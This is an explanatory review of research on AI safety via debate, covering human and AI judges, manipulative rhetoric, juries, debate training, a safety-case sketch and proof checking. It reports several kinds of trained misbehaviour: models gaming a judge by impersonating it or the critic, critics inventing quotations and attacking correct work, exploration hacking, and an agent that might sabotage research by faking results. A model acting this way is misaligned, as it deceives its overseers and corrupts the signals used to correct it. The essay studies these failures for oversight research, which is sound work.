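Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. People knew little about these topics, while the larger models could already answer most of the questions correctly, so a persuasive case for the falsehood could turn more of their right answers into wrong ones. The columns with beliefs in the prompt are harder to interpret, because the prompt told the judge to answer from the given perspective but to revise it for sufficiently strong reasons. A judge that kept a false belief may just have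 been following the first instruction.

The researchers then formed panels of three or seven AI judges, giving some the right belief in their prompts and others the wrong one. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, discussion lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. The study counted the panels that failed to agree, about 16 of 386, as wrong, so part of the drop may be due to deadlock rather than persuasion. When the judges did not have to agree, accuracy was about the same before discussion (50.5%) and after (50.0%). Voting by these panels was not significantly more accurate than a single judge, and seven judges did no better than three.

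Discussion clearly improved accuracy only in panels of seven judges drawn from five different models, where it rose from 58.3% to 64.3%. In panels of seven Claude copies, accuracy fell from 50.9% to 48.1%. In the mixed panels, outnumbered judges switched to the right answer 27.8% of the time when they started out wrong, and abandoned it 11.1% of the time when they started out right. Among the Claude copies, these rates were 8.6% and 16.5%, so outnumbered judges were more likely to be persuaded out of a right answer than into one.

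Each judge in the mixed panels also had a demographic persona, such as a religion and a political affiliation, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the personas from that of the models. The errors were also artificial, because all five models had usually learned the correct answer in training and a prompt then told them otherwise. Discussion may only have given them more chances to return to that answer. It could not have done so if all five had learned the same misconception in training.

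### Rhetoric that moves verdicts

Carro and colleagues' debaters had instructions to persuade, but no particular weakness to aim at. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, gave theirs four:

- **Anchoring:** the speaker keeps returning to facts from the opening speech and treats them as the frame for everything else.
- **Fallacies:** the speaker relies on one faulty form of reasoning, such as a false choice between two options.
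- **Jargon:** the speaker uses legal or forensic terms that add nothing to the argument.
- **Verbosity:** the speaker takes more words and more supporting detail to reach the same conclusion.

The debates were about four short detective stories with known culprits. One AI debater accused the culprit, and the other accused the innocent suspect whom readers of the story most often blame. Each debater spoke three times. The final analysis covered 369 people. Each person read one debate, but not the story, and said who they thought was guilty.

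Across the four techniques, verdicts moved 8.6 percentage points towards the manipulated side, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.9 to 14.2 points. The estimates for individual techniques ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for verbosity, but none was statistically significant, since only about 75 people judged the debates for each technique. The study therefore shows that some of these techniques work, but it cannot identify which ones.

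People chose the first speaker 66.9% of the time when that speaker used the rhetoric and 49.7% of the time when the second speaker did. The average of 8.6 points is half of that difference. In the unmanipulated debates, people chose the first speaker 70.8% of the time, so the techniques appeared to help only the second speaker. However, just 72 people saw an unmanipulated debate, and the pattern could be due to chance.

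Liu and colleagues had also tested every manipulated debate on six AI models. They kept a debate only if at least one model moved towards the manipulated side and none moved away, and otherwise regenerated it. The 8.6 points therefore measure the effect of rhetoric that had already swayed at least one AI judge. Ordinary padding or jargon would probably have less effect.

A more serious limitation is that the opponent could not answer the rhetoric, because the researchers rewrote only the manipulated side's speeches and kept the other side's word for word. In a real debate, an opponent who saw a false choice could point it out, which is the protection debate is supposed to offer. This might well have helped, since the 30% of participants who correctly identified the manipulated side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. However, they were no better at finding the culprit.

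Participants named the culprit just over half the time, whether or not the debate contained manipulation. They were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second, which Liu and colleagues interpret as an effect of speaking order. But each story had one fixed order, so the comparison is between two pairs of stories, which may have differed in difficulty.

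### Juries against judge hacking

A debater can also exploit a judge by steering the debate towards questions the judge gets wrong. UK AISI's *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* explains why this makes even rare errors matter. People might misjudge only 1% of the questions they normally meet, but if debaters trained to win learned to steer towards those questions, the judge would be wrong most of the time.

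The post proposes letting Bob, who attacks the claim, overrule the judge on a small share of all possible questions. With ideal debaters, Alice then wins only if her argument can survive that many errors. A reader objected that Bob could use his whole allowance on the few questions relevant to one argument. In the square-root example, questions about whether a limit exists are a tiny share of all questions, but a proof of convergence depends on them. The same reader asked how to measure people's error rate without knowing the right answers. The reply was that larger teams of experts with more time can sometimes supply better answers to check people's judgments against. Otherwise, developers could raise the allowance until debate stops being useful and then lower it a little.

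Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) argue that systematic errors could let a dishonest debater win and that a diverse jury may reduce the risk. Carro and colleagues designed their panels partly to test that idea. Irving had suggested similar measures in 2025, when he posted UK AISI's agenda. These included pooling several people's ratings, weighting them by confidence and letting raters talk to each other first.

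According to the jury theorem, a majority vote helps against a trick only if the trick fools fewer than half of the potential jurors. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, individuals chose the manipulated side 58.6% of the time. A majority of seven independent jurors, each with the same chance of choosing that side, would choose it about 68% of the time, so voting would make the manipulation more effective. Diversity helps only if it brings in enough people who aren't fooled by the trick.

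The human groups in Carro and colleagues' study fit this reasoning, because their votes mostly reflected the majority's general belief. A jury with mixed beliefs is therefore safer than a uniform one when nobody knows which belief is right. The gain in mixed AI panels also suggests this, although their errors came from prompts.

Weighting votes by confidence has less support. After a debate on a scientific topic, judgments made with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100 were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for all judgments in that sample. But in Liu and colleagues' study, participants who rated their confidence 6 or 7 out of 7 were right less than half the time. Confidence may predict accuracy when some jurors know more than others, but predict it poorly when they are all reacting to the same speech.

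Neither experiment fully tests the jury proposal. Carro and colleagues' debaters defended fixed statements, so the results concern typical debates. Voudouris, Witte and Akata worry about the worst claims that a debater could find after learning what a jury gets wrong. Testing that would require debaters that train against a jury and a comparison between uniform and deliberately varied juries of people.

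### From facts and detective stories to proofs

A lay judge of a debate over the five-step proof has the proof itself and can see that nothing before step 3 shows that a limit exists. In the debate over Concorde, a judge who has never heard of the plane can't confirm from the transcript that it flew, and has to decide which debater sounds more believable. The results on facts may therefore understate how much debate helps with proofs when the objection is short and checkable, and may overstate it when following the objection takes training, since anyone can understand a claim about a flight ban.

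Detective stories are closer to theoretical arguments in that both sides have the same evidence and disagree about what follows from it. One of the fallacies in the study was begging the question, which is also the error in the five-step proof, since it assumes convergence. But clues only make a suspect's guilt more or less likely, whereas a counterexample such as 3, 7, 47 settles whether the proof's method is valid. Liu and colleagues caution that the effects may differ in scientific discourse.

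Their participants who cited physical evidence in their explanations were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. This could mean that judges should concentrate on checkable details, or only that the physical evidence in these four stories happened to point to the culprit. For proofs, the equivalent instruction would be to ignore the debaters' general assessments and examine the one line in dispute.

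Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, list biased judgment and limited expertise as separate bottlenecks in human supervision. Using expert judges removes only the second. In Liu and colleagues' study, familiarity with detective stories did not improve accuracy, but that is a weak stand-in for professional knowledge. A mathematician would probably recognise the missing convergence proof as soon as an opponent mentioned it. However, the courtroom research that Liu and colleagues cite found that even trained judges are susceptible to anchoring.

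In philosophy, the expert's prior beliefs may be the larger obstacle. Carro and colleagues deliberately chose topics on which people had weak opinions, yet most of those who began with the wrong general belief still picked the false statement after the debate. A philosopher who has defended a position for twenty years will probably be harder to persuade. A useful experiment would measure how often a debate convinces such a judge that an argument for their own view fails. It could use Carro and colleagues' method of recording beliefs beforehand and counting changes in both directions, provided the arguments had flaws that people on both sides accept as flaws.

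## Experiments in which models are trained by debate

Almost none of the debaters described so far had been trained on earlier debates, although the original proposal was meant for training models this way. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, each attempt gets a score, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. If the score is a judge's verdict, training strengthens whatever wins, whether that is a sound argument or a trick. Training can turn a trick that a debater used once in a thousand debates into its usual method. A judge may therefore cope badly with trained debaters even if it copes well with untrained ones.

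Radhakrishnan's early experiments at Anthropic, in 2023, brought no significant gain in the judge's accuracy. A year later, Arnesen and colleagues reported the first clear gain. They had Llama 3 8B debate copies of itself about stories that the judge couldn't read. Training compared speeches for the same side and favoured those that made the judge more confident in that side. They fine-tuned the judge, GPT-4 Turbo, on human verdicts because the original model agreed with a lone consultant 72% of the time. Training the debaters raised the judge's accuracy on debates by four percentage points, while training consultants to persuade brought no such improvement.

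The researchers assigned the sides, however, so half of the speeches defended wrong answers. The result shows that skilled debaters can help a judge, but not that debating improves a model's own answers. In newer experiments, the model chooses its own answer, and researchers measure whether its answers improve.

### A solver, a critic and a frozen judge

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind, August 2026) reports the most thorough of these experiments. In RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), an AI judge supplies the score. Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting errors in the scoring instead of doing the task well.

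1. Alice reads a competition mathematics problem, reasons in private, and writes a solution that ends in a final answer.
2. Bob reads the solution, reasons in private, and writes a short critique.
3. The judge reads both and votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is right.
4. Alice's reward is the share of votes in her favour, and Bob gets the rest. If she wins six votes out of eight, she gets 0.75 and he gets 0.25.

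A single model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class plays both roles and learns from both. The judge is the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which training does not change. On its own, the judge solves about 67% of the problems kept out of training. The debating model starts slightly below that level but soon exceeds it, so a weaker model ends up supervising a stronger one.

Kenton and colleagues compared debate with a baseline in which Alice faces the same judge without Bob. They also trained a model on the true answers, as a rough upper limit. In the debate and baseline runs, they used the true answers only for measurement.

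Their measure of reward hacking is a fall in the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) between the judge's verdicts and the truth. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts have no relation to the truth:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

TP and FN count the right answers that the judge accepts and rejects, and FP and TN count the wrong answers that it accepts and rejects. Suppose Alice gets 70 of 100 problems right, and the judge accepts 65 of the right answers and 10 of the wrong ones. The MCC is then 0.63. If she learns to be more convincing without getting better at mathematics, the judge might accept 69 right answers and 25 wrong ones. The share of her answers that the judge accepts rises from 75% to 94%, but the MCC falls to 0.29.

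### What happened to the judge

Without Bob, Alice hacked the judge. Alice's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell, and the judge's MCC declined steadily. With Bob, the MCC stayed stable for much longer, and accuracy levelled off instead of falling. On problems kept out of training, peak accuracy was 74.7% with debate, 72.6% for the baseline and 77.3% for the model trained on true answers. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline and the model trained on true answers.

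A gain of two points is small, and Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important. The baseline's 72.6% is its highest score during training, which the researchers could identify only because they had the answers. Without an answer key, a developer wouldn't know when to stop and would probably train past the peak. The 45% is also less precise than it looks, because the upper limit comes from a single training run and the statistical comparison treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

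The main trick Alice learned in the baseline was crudely inserting comments that seemed to come from the judge or Bob. By 30% of the way through training, she was doing this about 90% of the time, and by 60%, almost always. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

A trick of this kind works on every problem, while a piece of mathematics helps with only some. Kenton and colleagues saw signs of this when they repeated the experiment with a fifth of the training problems. On new problems, the smaller set hurt the model trained on true answers much more than the one trained to please the judge. Learning to fool a judge may therefore take fewer examples than learning the subject.

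Debate prevented the impersonation, although Alice still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed. Bob learned to point out steps she had skipped, which the judge found convincing. He also learned to quibble, for instance over whether a problem meant real or complex numbers, but this rarely won him a majority of the votes.

The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its verdict to fewer than fifty words. The weakened judge's MCC held up best when it saw a solution, a critique and a rebuttal from Alice, less well without the rebuttal, and worst with the solution alone. Training with the weakened judge and a rebuttal produced a solver almost as accurate as training with the normal judge and no rebuttal. In preliminary runs, rebuttals hadn't helped the normal judge, probably because its performance was already stable. These results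 give some support to longer debates when the judge can't solve the problem itself, but the speeches were poor. Bob invented quotations and falsely accused Alice of misreading the question, and she answered in capitals and bold type.

### Keeping the critic from winning everything

Bob has an advantage because he sees Alice's solution before he attacks it, while she has to write one that will withstand any attack he might make. In preliminary runs with no length limit, his critiques grew much longer. Because the judge favoured long answers, he soon won on almost every problem, and Alice's accuracy collapsed. The main experiments therefore penalised Bob for exceeding 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, which kept the game balanced.

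This is why Kenton and colleagues expect trained debaters to hack the judge unless the rules restrict them. But the restriction can also keep debaters from making true objections that are long. Bob could explain the gap in the square-root proof in twenty words. An objection to a philosophical argument may have to separate two meanings of a term, give a case where only one of them applies, and block the obvious reply, which is hard to do in 150 words.

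Instructions alone did not constrain the models when training rewarded other behavior. Bob's usual prompt instructed him to confirm correct solutions, and early in training he often conceded. By the end he rarely did, because he was rewarded only when Alice lost. The reward also overrode a prompt instructing Alice to give wrong answers, and her accuracy recovered to about the usual peak. Kenton and colleagues call this a relatively mild test, since a model that had learned to deceive might be harder to correct than one that was only told to.

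The DeepMind team is fairly relaxed about Bob's dishonesty. In their post on *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, they explain that a developer would keep only Alice's first response and discard the rest of the debate. Bob's role is to make her solutions withstand attack, so he argues his side whether or not it is right. This is a reasonable approach if the aim is to train a better solver. But someone who wants a model to check an existing argument needs a critic that can also approve a sound one, and this training gives Bob no reason to do so.

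In a separate experiment, the researchers froze Alice and rewarded Bob for classifying her answers correctly. He learned to do this reasonably well, so his ability to recognise errors was not the main obstacle. When they rewarded him for convincing the judge of the correct verdict instead, he improved only slowly. They suspect that the judge's verdicts were too erratic for Bob to learn from or too hard to change. This resembles the finding in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that a better-informed critic is useful only if the judge examines its criticisms.

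Two simpler remedies made matters worse. Asking the judge to choose between two of Alice's solutions sped up the hacking, because the judge often preferred one for reasons other than correctness. Making Alice write short numbered steps, as in the square-root proof, lowered her peak accuracy and made the subsequent decline steeper.

### A similar game in which the critic hacked the judge

At about the same time, Wells and colleagues (2026) trained a solver and a critic on competition mathematics, and their results seem less encouraging. The solver became more accurate, and with a weak judge it did better than a solver trained without a critic. But the critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language, and the judge rejected more and more correct answers. In a longer version of the game, the critic first said that the solution appeared correct, then condemned it in the final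 turn, when the solver could no longer reply.

A solver can improve while its judge gets worse, probably because training compares several attempts at the same problem. Suppose a judge under pressure from the critic accepts 20% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones. It rejects most correct solutions, but their average reward is still four times that of wrong ones, so training still favours them. The signal disappears only when the critic wins nearly every time, because correct and wrong attempts then both score close to zero.

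Kenton and colleagues attribute some of the difference between the two studies to how capable the models were at the start. Wells and colleagues' model, Qwen3-30B, had already largely mastered its problem set, so they made the task harder by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens. Part of the model's gain in accuracy could therefore come from learning to fit a solution within that limit. The DeepMind model had more mathematics left to learn, and so had more ways to earn reward honestly.

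The length of the critiques probably matters more. The Qwen critic could write several hundred words, while Bob could write at most 150, and Bob also dominated the game when he had no limit. The strength of the judge matters too, but it can't be the whole explanation. When Wells and colleagues replaced their weaker judge, Llama 3.1 8B, with the same model as the debaters, the critic still learned to win with bad objections, only more slowly. Having the last word doesn't explain the difference either, because Bob also had it in the main DeepMind experiment. Nobody has yet varied these features one at a time, and Wells and colleagues' published curves come from a single random seed.

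### Selection in place of training

Gould and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment used best-of-N, a substitute for training that needs less compute. A model writes N answers, and the researchers keep the one that the judge scores highest. A larger N selects more strongly for high scores from the judge, but the model itself doesn't change.

For each question, they generated 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. This took about 52,500 calls to the debating model and cost about $500 per question with Claude Sonnet 4.6. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, scored every exchange. The researchers could apply selection pressure to each role separately. For example, they could pick the solution that did best against an average critique, or the one that did best against the most damaging critiques. Their main results cover 28 questions in programming, logic puzzles and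 formal proofs in Lean.

When solutions to programming questions were selected by the judge's score alone, they won more often but became less accurate. Adding a critic reversed this. Adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further on programming and the puzzles but lowered it on Lean proofs. The solver might have improved just from using more tokens, so the researchers compared debate with giving the solver extra thinking time equal to the length of the debate. Debate still did better on programming and the puzzles, but worse on Lean proofs.

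Selecting the best critiques made no measurable difference. A critic guided only by a prompt worked about as well as an optimised one. This seems to conflict with the DeepMind experiments. Preliminary runs there with a frozen critic did no better than the baseline, and Kenton and colleagues concluded that Bob must learn alongside Alice.

Both results could be right, because the solver was under very different pressure in each experiment. Choosing the best of 20 solutions only finds tricks that the model already produces occasionally. The solver can't learn a trick on one problem and reuse it on the next, as Alice did when she learned to impersonate the judge. Over a long training run, a solver has time to learn what a fixed critic always misses. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges this limitation and says its method would also miss a small benefit from better critics. If this explanation is right,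 a fixed critic is adequate for choosing among a few drafts of an argument, but not for training the model that writes them.

### A reward for answers instead of proofs

The judge in Kenton and colleagues' experiment judged whether Alice's final answer was right, and the accuracy figures also measure only final answers. The rise to 74.7% therefore doesn't show that debate training produces sound arguments.

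Under this rule, the square-root proof should earn Alice full marks because its answer is right, and Bob should earn nothing for a valid objection to step 3. In practice, the judge often rewarded Bob for pointing out skipped steps, so training may have encouraged more complete solutions anyway, though the experiment didn't measure whether it did.

The rule also makes judging harder. When Bob finds a real gap, the judge can't simply reject the solution, because the answer may still be right. It has to work out the answer itself, which debate was supposed to make unnecessary. A judge that scored the reasoning would only have to decide whether the gap was real. Debate might work better if the reasoning were scored, but the researchers would then need experts to mark whole solutions to measure its success.

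Training also makes a shared misconception more harmful. Alice and Bob are the same model, and the judge comes from the same family, so all three could miss the same gap in a proof. In a single debate, that leads to one wrong verdict, but in training the reward also makes Alice more likely to write proofs with that kind of gap.

### A safety case built on debate training

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute imagines an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for instance by faking results. The agent works in a sealed data centre for perhaps twelve hours, replacing one or two weeks of human labour, and sends out something like a research paper. The developers then reset the data centre. To show that this is safe, they would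 have to defend four claims:

1. **Skill:** training has taught the model to play the debate game about as well as it can be played, so neither debater could gain much by changing strategy.
2. **Honesty:** a model that plays this well gives correct answers in all but a small share of cases.
3. **Stability:** that share stays small while the system is in use, because debate training continues.
4. **Tolerance:** errors at that rate can't add up to unacceptable harm.

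Some direct evidence supports the claim about skill. Kenton and colleagues matched Alice and Bob against opponents from slightly earlier and later stages of training. Bob seemed to stop improving after about 25% of training and Alice after about 40%. Their strategies didn't cycle, as they would have if each new one had lost to an old one. The game had apparently settled, but possibly on mediocre play. The separate test in which Bob learned to classify answers suggests that he had abilities he didn't use in the game.

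The sketch assumes prover-estimator debate, in which Bob assigns probabilities to Alice's sub-claims. The evidence for this kind of debate is worse. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained small Llama models to play it on questions about long stories. Alice's play hardly changed during training, and her average reward stayed negative or close to zero. Bob's accuracy stayed around 60%, and in a sample debate his estimates stayed near 50% even though he could read the story. Alice's sub-claims often had little to do with the claim they were meant to support.

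Guan and Hou interpret this as a mismatch between the game's incentives and what training can teach, and not merely a problem of scale. That seems premature, because their main model had only one billion parameters, and an experiment on a model unable to break a claim into relevant parts can't show whether the rules reward doing so honestly. They also tried models with three and eight billion parameters, but the largest took four days to train for 120 steps. The experiment does show that training may fail to find good strategies even when they have been proven to exist.

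A deeper worry about skill is exploration hacking, in which a model deliberately avoids strategies that training would reward. For example, Bob might never mention a certain kind of flaw, so training would never teach him to look for it. Buhl and colleagues want evidence that the debaters aren't passing up large rewards this way, but admit that nobody yet knows how to get it. One idea is to keep training Bob against a fixed Alice and see whether her reward falls. A reader of UK AISI's post about the sketch objected that ruling out exploration hacking completely would be almost as hard as solving AI alignment as a whole.

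The experiments matter to the claim about honesty mostly because of what they show about the judge, the weakest part of that claim. Buhl and colleagues are concerned only with the judge's systematic errors, since random ones should average out during training, and systematic errors are what Alice and Bob learned to exploit. The debate-trained model's error rate also remained high. It failed on about a quarter of new problems, and the sketch counts these failures against honesty because it defines honesty as giving correct answers. Most of them were probably due to lack of ability, since the model trained on true answers failed on 23%.

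The sketch also raises two doubts about using debate for theoretical work, both familiar from the theory of debate. Prover-estimator debate has no cross-examination to catch a debater who changes the meaning of a term between sub-claims, and some true conclusions may rest on experience that no one can turn into a step-by-step argument.

None of these experiments tested a system in use, but the DeepMind results are indirectly relevant to stability. The sketch relies on continued training to keep the error rate low. Continued training reduced accuracy in the baseline, while accuracy held steady with debate, though the kind of problem stayed the same throughout. The claim that some errors are tolerable depends on the setting rather than on these results. If the agent takes 1,000 actions in a run and 1% are bad, that makes about ten bad actions, which is safe if sabotage would take a hundred.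 The calculation fails if the bad actions are concentrated in a few runs or if separate runs can coordinate.

Buhl and colleagues conclude that their argument is not strong with current techniques. Their sketch excludes value judgements but includes conceptual questions about AI research. In the discussion of UK AISI's post, a reader worried that in philosophy, human judgement may not withstand debaters trained to win, because people readily accept wrong philosophical arguments and are then hard to talk out of them. Someone replied that Newtonian physics is wrong but reliable within known limits, and that debate might similarly show when a question falls outside the range where an existing theory can be trusted, even if it couldn't establish the right theory. The reader answered that nobody can say where those limits are in philosophy.

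## Evidence from proofs, physics problems and conceptual arguments

The training experiments rewarded correct answers, and most of the other experiments also graded only answers. A few recent studies assess theoretical work itself, but the standards they use vary widely in strength. A computer can check a fully formal proof line by line, and physicists can redo a calculation, but the best available standard for a philosophical argument is usually expert judgment.

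### A critic, and a critic of the critic

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model on whole proofs instead of final answers. They began with a verifier, a model that lists a proof's faults and then gives it a mark. A complete and rigorous proof gets 1, a sound proof with minor errors or omitted details gets 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error or critical gap gets 0. Mathematicians had marked a sample of proofs on this scale, and training rewarded the verifier for matching their marks.

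A verifier can earn this reward in full even when its criticisms are wrong. The five-step proof about square roots deserves 0 because step 3 assumes convergence, but a verifier that misses this and calls the squaring in step 4 a fatal error also gives 0 and earns the full reward. Shao and colleagues fixed this by adding a meta-verifier, a model that checks whether the alleged faults exist and whether they justify the mark. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score, so a verifier that invented a fault no longer earned the full reward. The average quality of the verifier's criticisms, as scored by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's marks stayed as accurate as before. Li and colleagues call this training debate-like because one model criticises a proof and another criticises the criticism.

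The meta-verifier can reject a false objection, but if the verifier misses a flaw in step 3, the meta-verifier has no objection to check. To catch missed flaws, Shao and colleagues relied on repeated readings. If the verifier detects a particular flaw in 5% of its readings, 64 separate readings have a 96% chance of catching it at least once. Repetition doesn't help with a flaw that the verifier never detects.

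Such a blind spot could also grow during training. In the last two rounds, automatic labelling entirely replaced human marking, and a proof got full marks if no reading produced a valid objection. Under that rule, a flawed proof is labelled correct if the verifier consistently misses the error, and the next verifier learns from that label. In quality checks, the labels agreed well with expert judgment, so this was probably rare in competition mathematics. It might be more common in a field where the models have seen fewer worked proofs.

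Shao and colleagues also trained a generator to write proofs and assess them. At first, when it wrote and judged a proof in one go, it tended to mark the proof correct even where the separate verifier easily found flaws. They therefore based 76% of the reward on the proof's mark and 24% on the accuracy of the self-assessment. A worthless proof earns 0.24 if the generator correctly marks it 0, and nothing if the generator marks it as perfect.

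For the hardest problems, the system wrote 64 candidate proofs, checked each one 64 times, and revised the best until one passed all 64 checks, for up to 16 rounds. Mathematicians marked the results. The model fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. Across these two competitions and the China Mathematical Olympiad, it fully solved 20 of 24 problems. All 20 solutions had passed every check, and on the other problems the model typically identified the real gaps in its own proofs.

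Here, unanimous approval from copies of one model was a good guide to whether a proof was right, but the sample is small. Even if none of the other four attempts passed every reading, 20 correct proofs out of 20 would still be consistent with flaws in up to 14% of the proofs that pass. A separate comparison with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 easier problems is weaker evidence, because DeepSeek's own verifier did the marking and the generator had been trained to satisfy it.

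General-purpose models make less reliable graders. In the 2026 measurements by Gonzalez and colleagues, the strongest judge passed 38% of the proofs that experts had failed. Whether repeated grading would help depends on whether the judge misses the same flaws each time. If every flawed proof has an independent 38% chance of passing each reading, less than 1% of them will pass five in a row. If the judge passes the same 38% every time, more readings won't help. Most likely the truth is somewhere in between, and giving a particular judge the same failed proofs several times would show where it falls.

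Some systems bring in models from other companies. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* describes a system built around a ChatGPT model. When it gets stuck, the system can consult a "council" of models including Claude and Gemini. It had the best score on the test, six or seven out of ten, but the score alone can't show whether the council contributed different ideas or the system simply made more attempts. The mathematician Mohammed Abouzaid told the magazine that some runs with many overlapping models cost almost $1,000 and still ended in a wrong answer.

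### What a machine-checked proof settles

Lean checks proofs without relying on the graders' judgment. Every step must follow by fixed rules from axioms, definitions or results already proved, and a small program checks that it does. Deriving L = √(2 + L) in step 3 therefore requires a proof that the sequence tends to L. Without one, Lean rejects the step, even if every model on a panel has approved it.

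*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) lists the "dying percolation conjecture", a problem about random networks, among the open problems that AI agents have solved, and cites a Lean version of the proof. A computer can check every line of a Lean proof, even one millions of lines long, so people can trust a proof that nobody could read. An equally long argument in English would not deserve the same confidence however many chatbots approved it, because a misconception they shared could affect any of its steps.

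A person still has to read the statement that Lean has checked. Consider two formal versions of the claim about square roots:

- If the sequence converges to L, then L = 2.
- The sequence converges to 2.

The five steps do prove the first version, and Lean would accept them. A careless user could then report that a computer had verified the original claim. The wording can also mislead in subtler ways. In Lean's mathematical library, Mathlib, every sequence has a "limit", which is an arbitrary value if the sequence doesn't converge. A theorem that the limit of a sequence has some property therefore doesn't by itself show that the sequence converges.

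The risk that a formal statement doesn't match its intended meaning is small for a famous conjecture such as the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis is a short statement about where one particular function equals zero, and thousands of mathematicians know what it should mean. The risk is much greater for a new theory with its own definitions. If those definitions contradict one another, nothing satisfies them, and every theorem about the objects they describe is trivially true. A model that hasn't seen the original wording can translate the formal statement back into ordinary language, so that a person can compare the two. But models that share a misreading may all produce the same wrong translation.

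A failed check in Lean is also less informative than a successful one. A correct argument may fail because nobody has yet formalised the background theory, or because the translation into Lean was clumsy. In philosophy, a formal check can at most establish that a conclusion follows from its premises, but the dispute is often about the premises.

### When the accepted answer was wrong

Physicists have no equivalent of Lean in everyday use, but they can repeat a calculation that has a definite result. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra and colleagues collected 50 unpublished problems from specialists in fields ranging from fluid flow to black holes. They describe these as "turn-the-crank" problems, in which known techniques extend an existing result. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. They asked for numerical answers that are hard to guess, which avoids disputes over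 whether two formulas are equivalent.

With web access, GPT-6 Astra solved 49 problems, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46, Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 34, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 27 and GLM 5.3 solved 21. Each agent made a single run, so small differences could be due to chance.

Astra had at first seemed to fail on several more problems. When Chandra and colleagues looked closer and consulted the contributors, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions. After the experts corrected these, Astra's answer was right in every such case. A lone dissent can therefore be correct even when the accepted answer comes from a specialist who has worked through the problem.

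The weight a dissent deserves depends heavily on which model dissents. All but one of Astra's disagreements with the original answer key were eventually resolved in its favour, whereas GLM still had 29 answers marked wrong after the corrections. A vote that counted these two models equally would have lost most of the information in Astra's answers. No vote among the five models could have beaten Astra, because it solved every problem that any of the others solved.

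The corrected key may still contain errors. Researchers tend to re-examine a solution when a strong model disagrees with it, and have less reason to do so when the model agrees. If Astra and the expert made the same error, Astra's answer would have looked correct. Some contributors had also used AI tools to solve their problems, which makes shared errors more likely.

Weaker models from three developers made the same conceptual mistake on a problem about black holes in a four-dimensional spacetime. The problem required the areas of certain surfaces, but without web access, three of the five models (Gemini, GLM and DeepSeek) calculated the lengths of curves instead. With web access, Gemini and GLM found the right background paper but used its five-dimensional formulas unchanged. A shared source can evidently mislead models, just as shared training can.

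*TheoPhysEval* graded only the numerical answers, which can be correct even when the derivation is wrong. This is less of a problem than in multiple-choice tests, because a flawed calculation will rarely produce the right decimal. The approach also covers only the last stage of theoretical work. As Chandra and colleagues point out, physicists must first construct a theory, choose a question worth asking, and turn it into a calculation, and at those stages there is no number to compare.

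### Rating arguments when the conclusion is disputed

*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2025) calls a question conceptual if people make progress on it by considering and debating arguments. Its main examples are philosophical questions, such as those about ethics, free will and consciousness. Its examples of non-conceptual questions include whether the Riemann hypothesis is true and whether a chemical causes cancer.

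Experts who disagree about free will can still agree that a particular argument about it is bad. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) bases its main test, LMCA, on this observation. LMCA contains 560 short texts that each defend a position in decision theory, philosophy, AI risk or a similar field, and 1,461 arguments against those positions. Expert raters scored each argument on seven scales, including correctness, strength and how central it is to the position, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. A model's score is the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts', multiplied by 100.

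Cooper and colleagues estimate that even a perfect judge would score only about 85 out of 100, because the experts' ratings contain noise. They based this on the agreement between four to six people who independently rated about 50 arguments and then spent seven to eight hours discussing them. Cooper also rated all but 16 of the arguments, so a model could score higher by sharing Cooper's philosophical leanings. The high agreement with the other raters makes this less worrying, though all of them may have similar training and interests.

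Two smaller tests make up the rest of the index. One checks whether a model's beliefs are consistent, for example by asking one copy how likely A is and another copy how likely it is that A and B are both true. The answers are inconsistent if the second probability is higher than the first, whatever A and B are. The test can therefore find some errors in philosophy without anyone knowing which view is right, although a model can be consistent and still wrong.

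The other test, DTBench, covers decisions in which someone or something can predict what the decider will do. Epoch AI notes that it separates 407 questions with objectively correct answers from 130 about attitudes. Newcomb's problem belongs to the second group, because decision theorists disagree about what to do in it. A reliable predictor has put a large prize in a closed box only if it expected the player to leave a second, smaller prize alone, and the player must decide whether to take both. Theorists can still agree on what a given theory recommends, and Claude Fable 5 correctly answered 98% of the 407 questions that have objective answers. So some steps of an argument in decision theory have a right answer that models can supply, while others depend on a choice between theories.

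Claude Opus 5 had the highest score on the whole index in August 2026, at 73.6, where 0 is random guessing. Cooper and colleagues estimate the ceiling at about 91. They loosely expected LMCA to start saturating within about a year, as scores had risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024.

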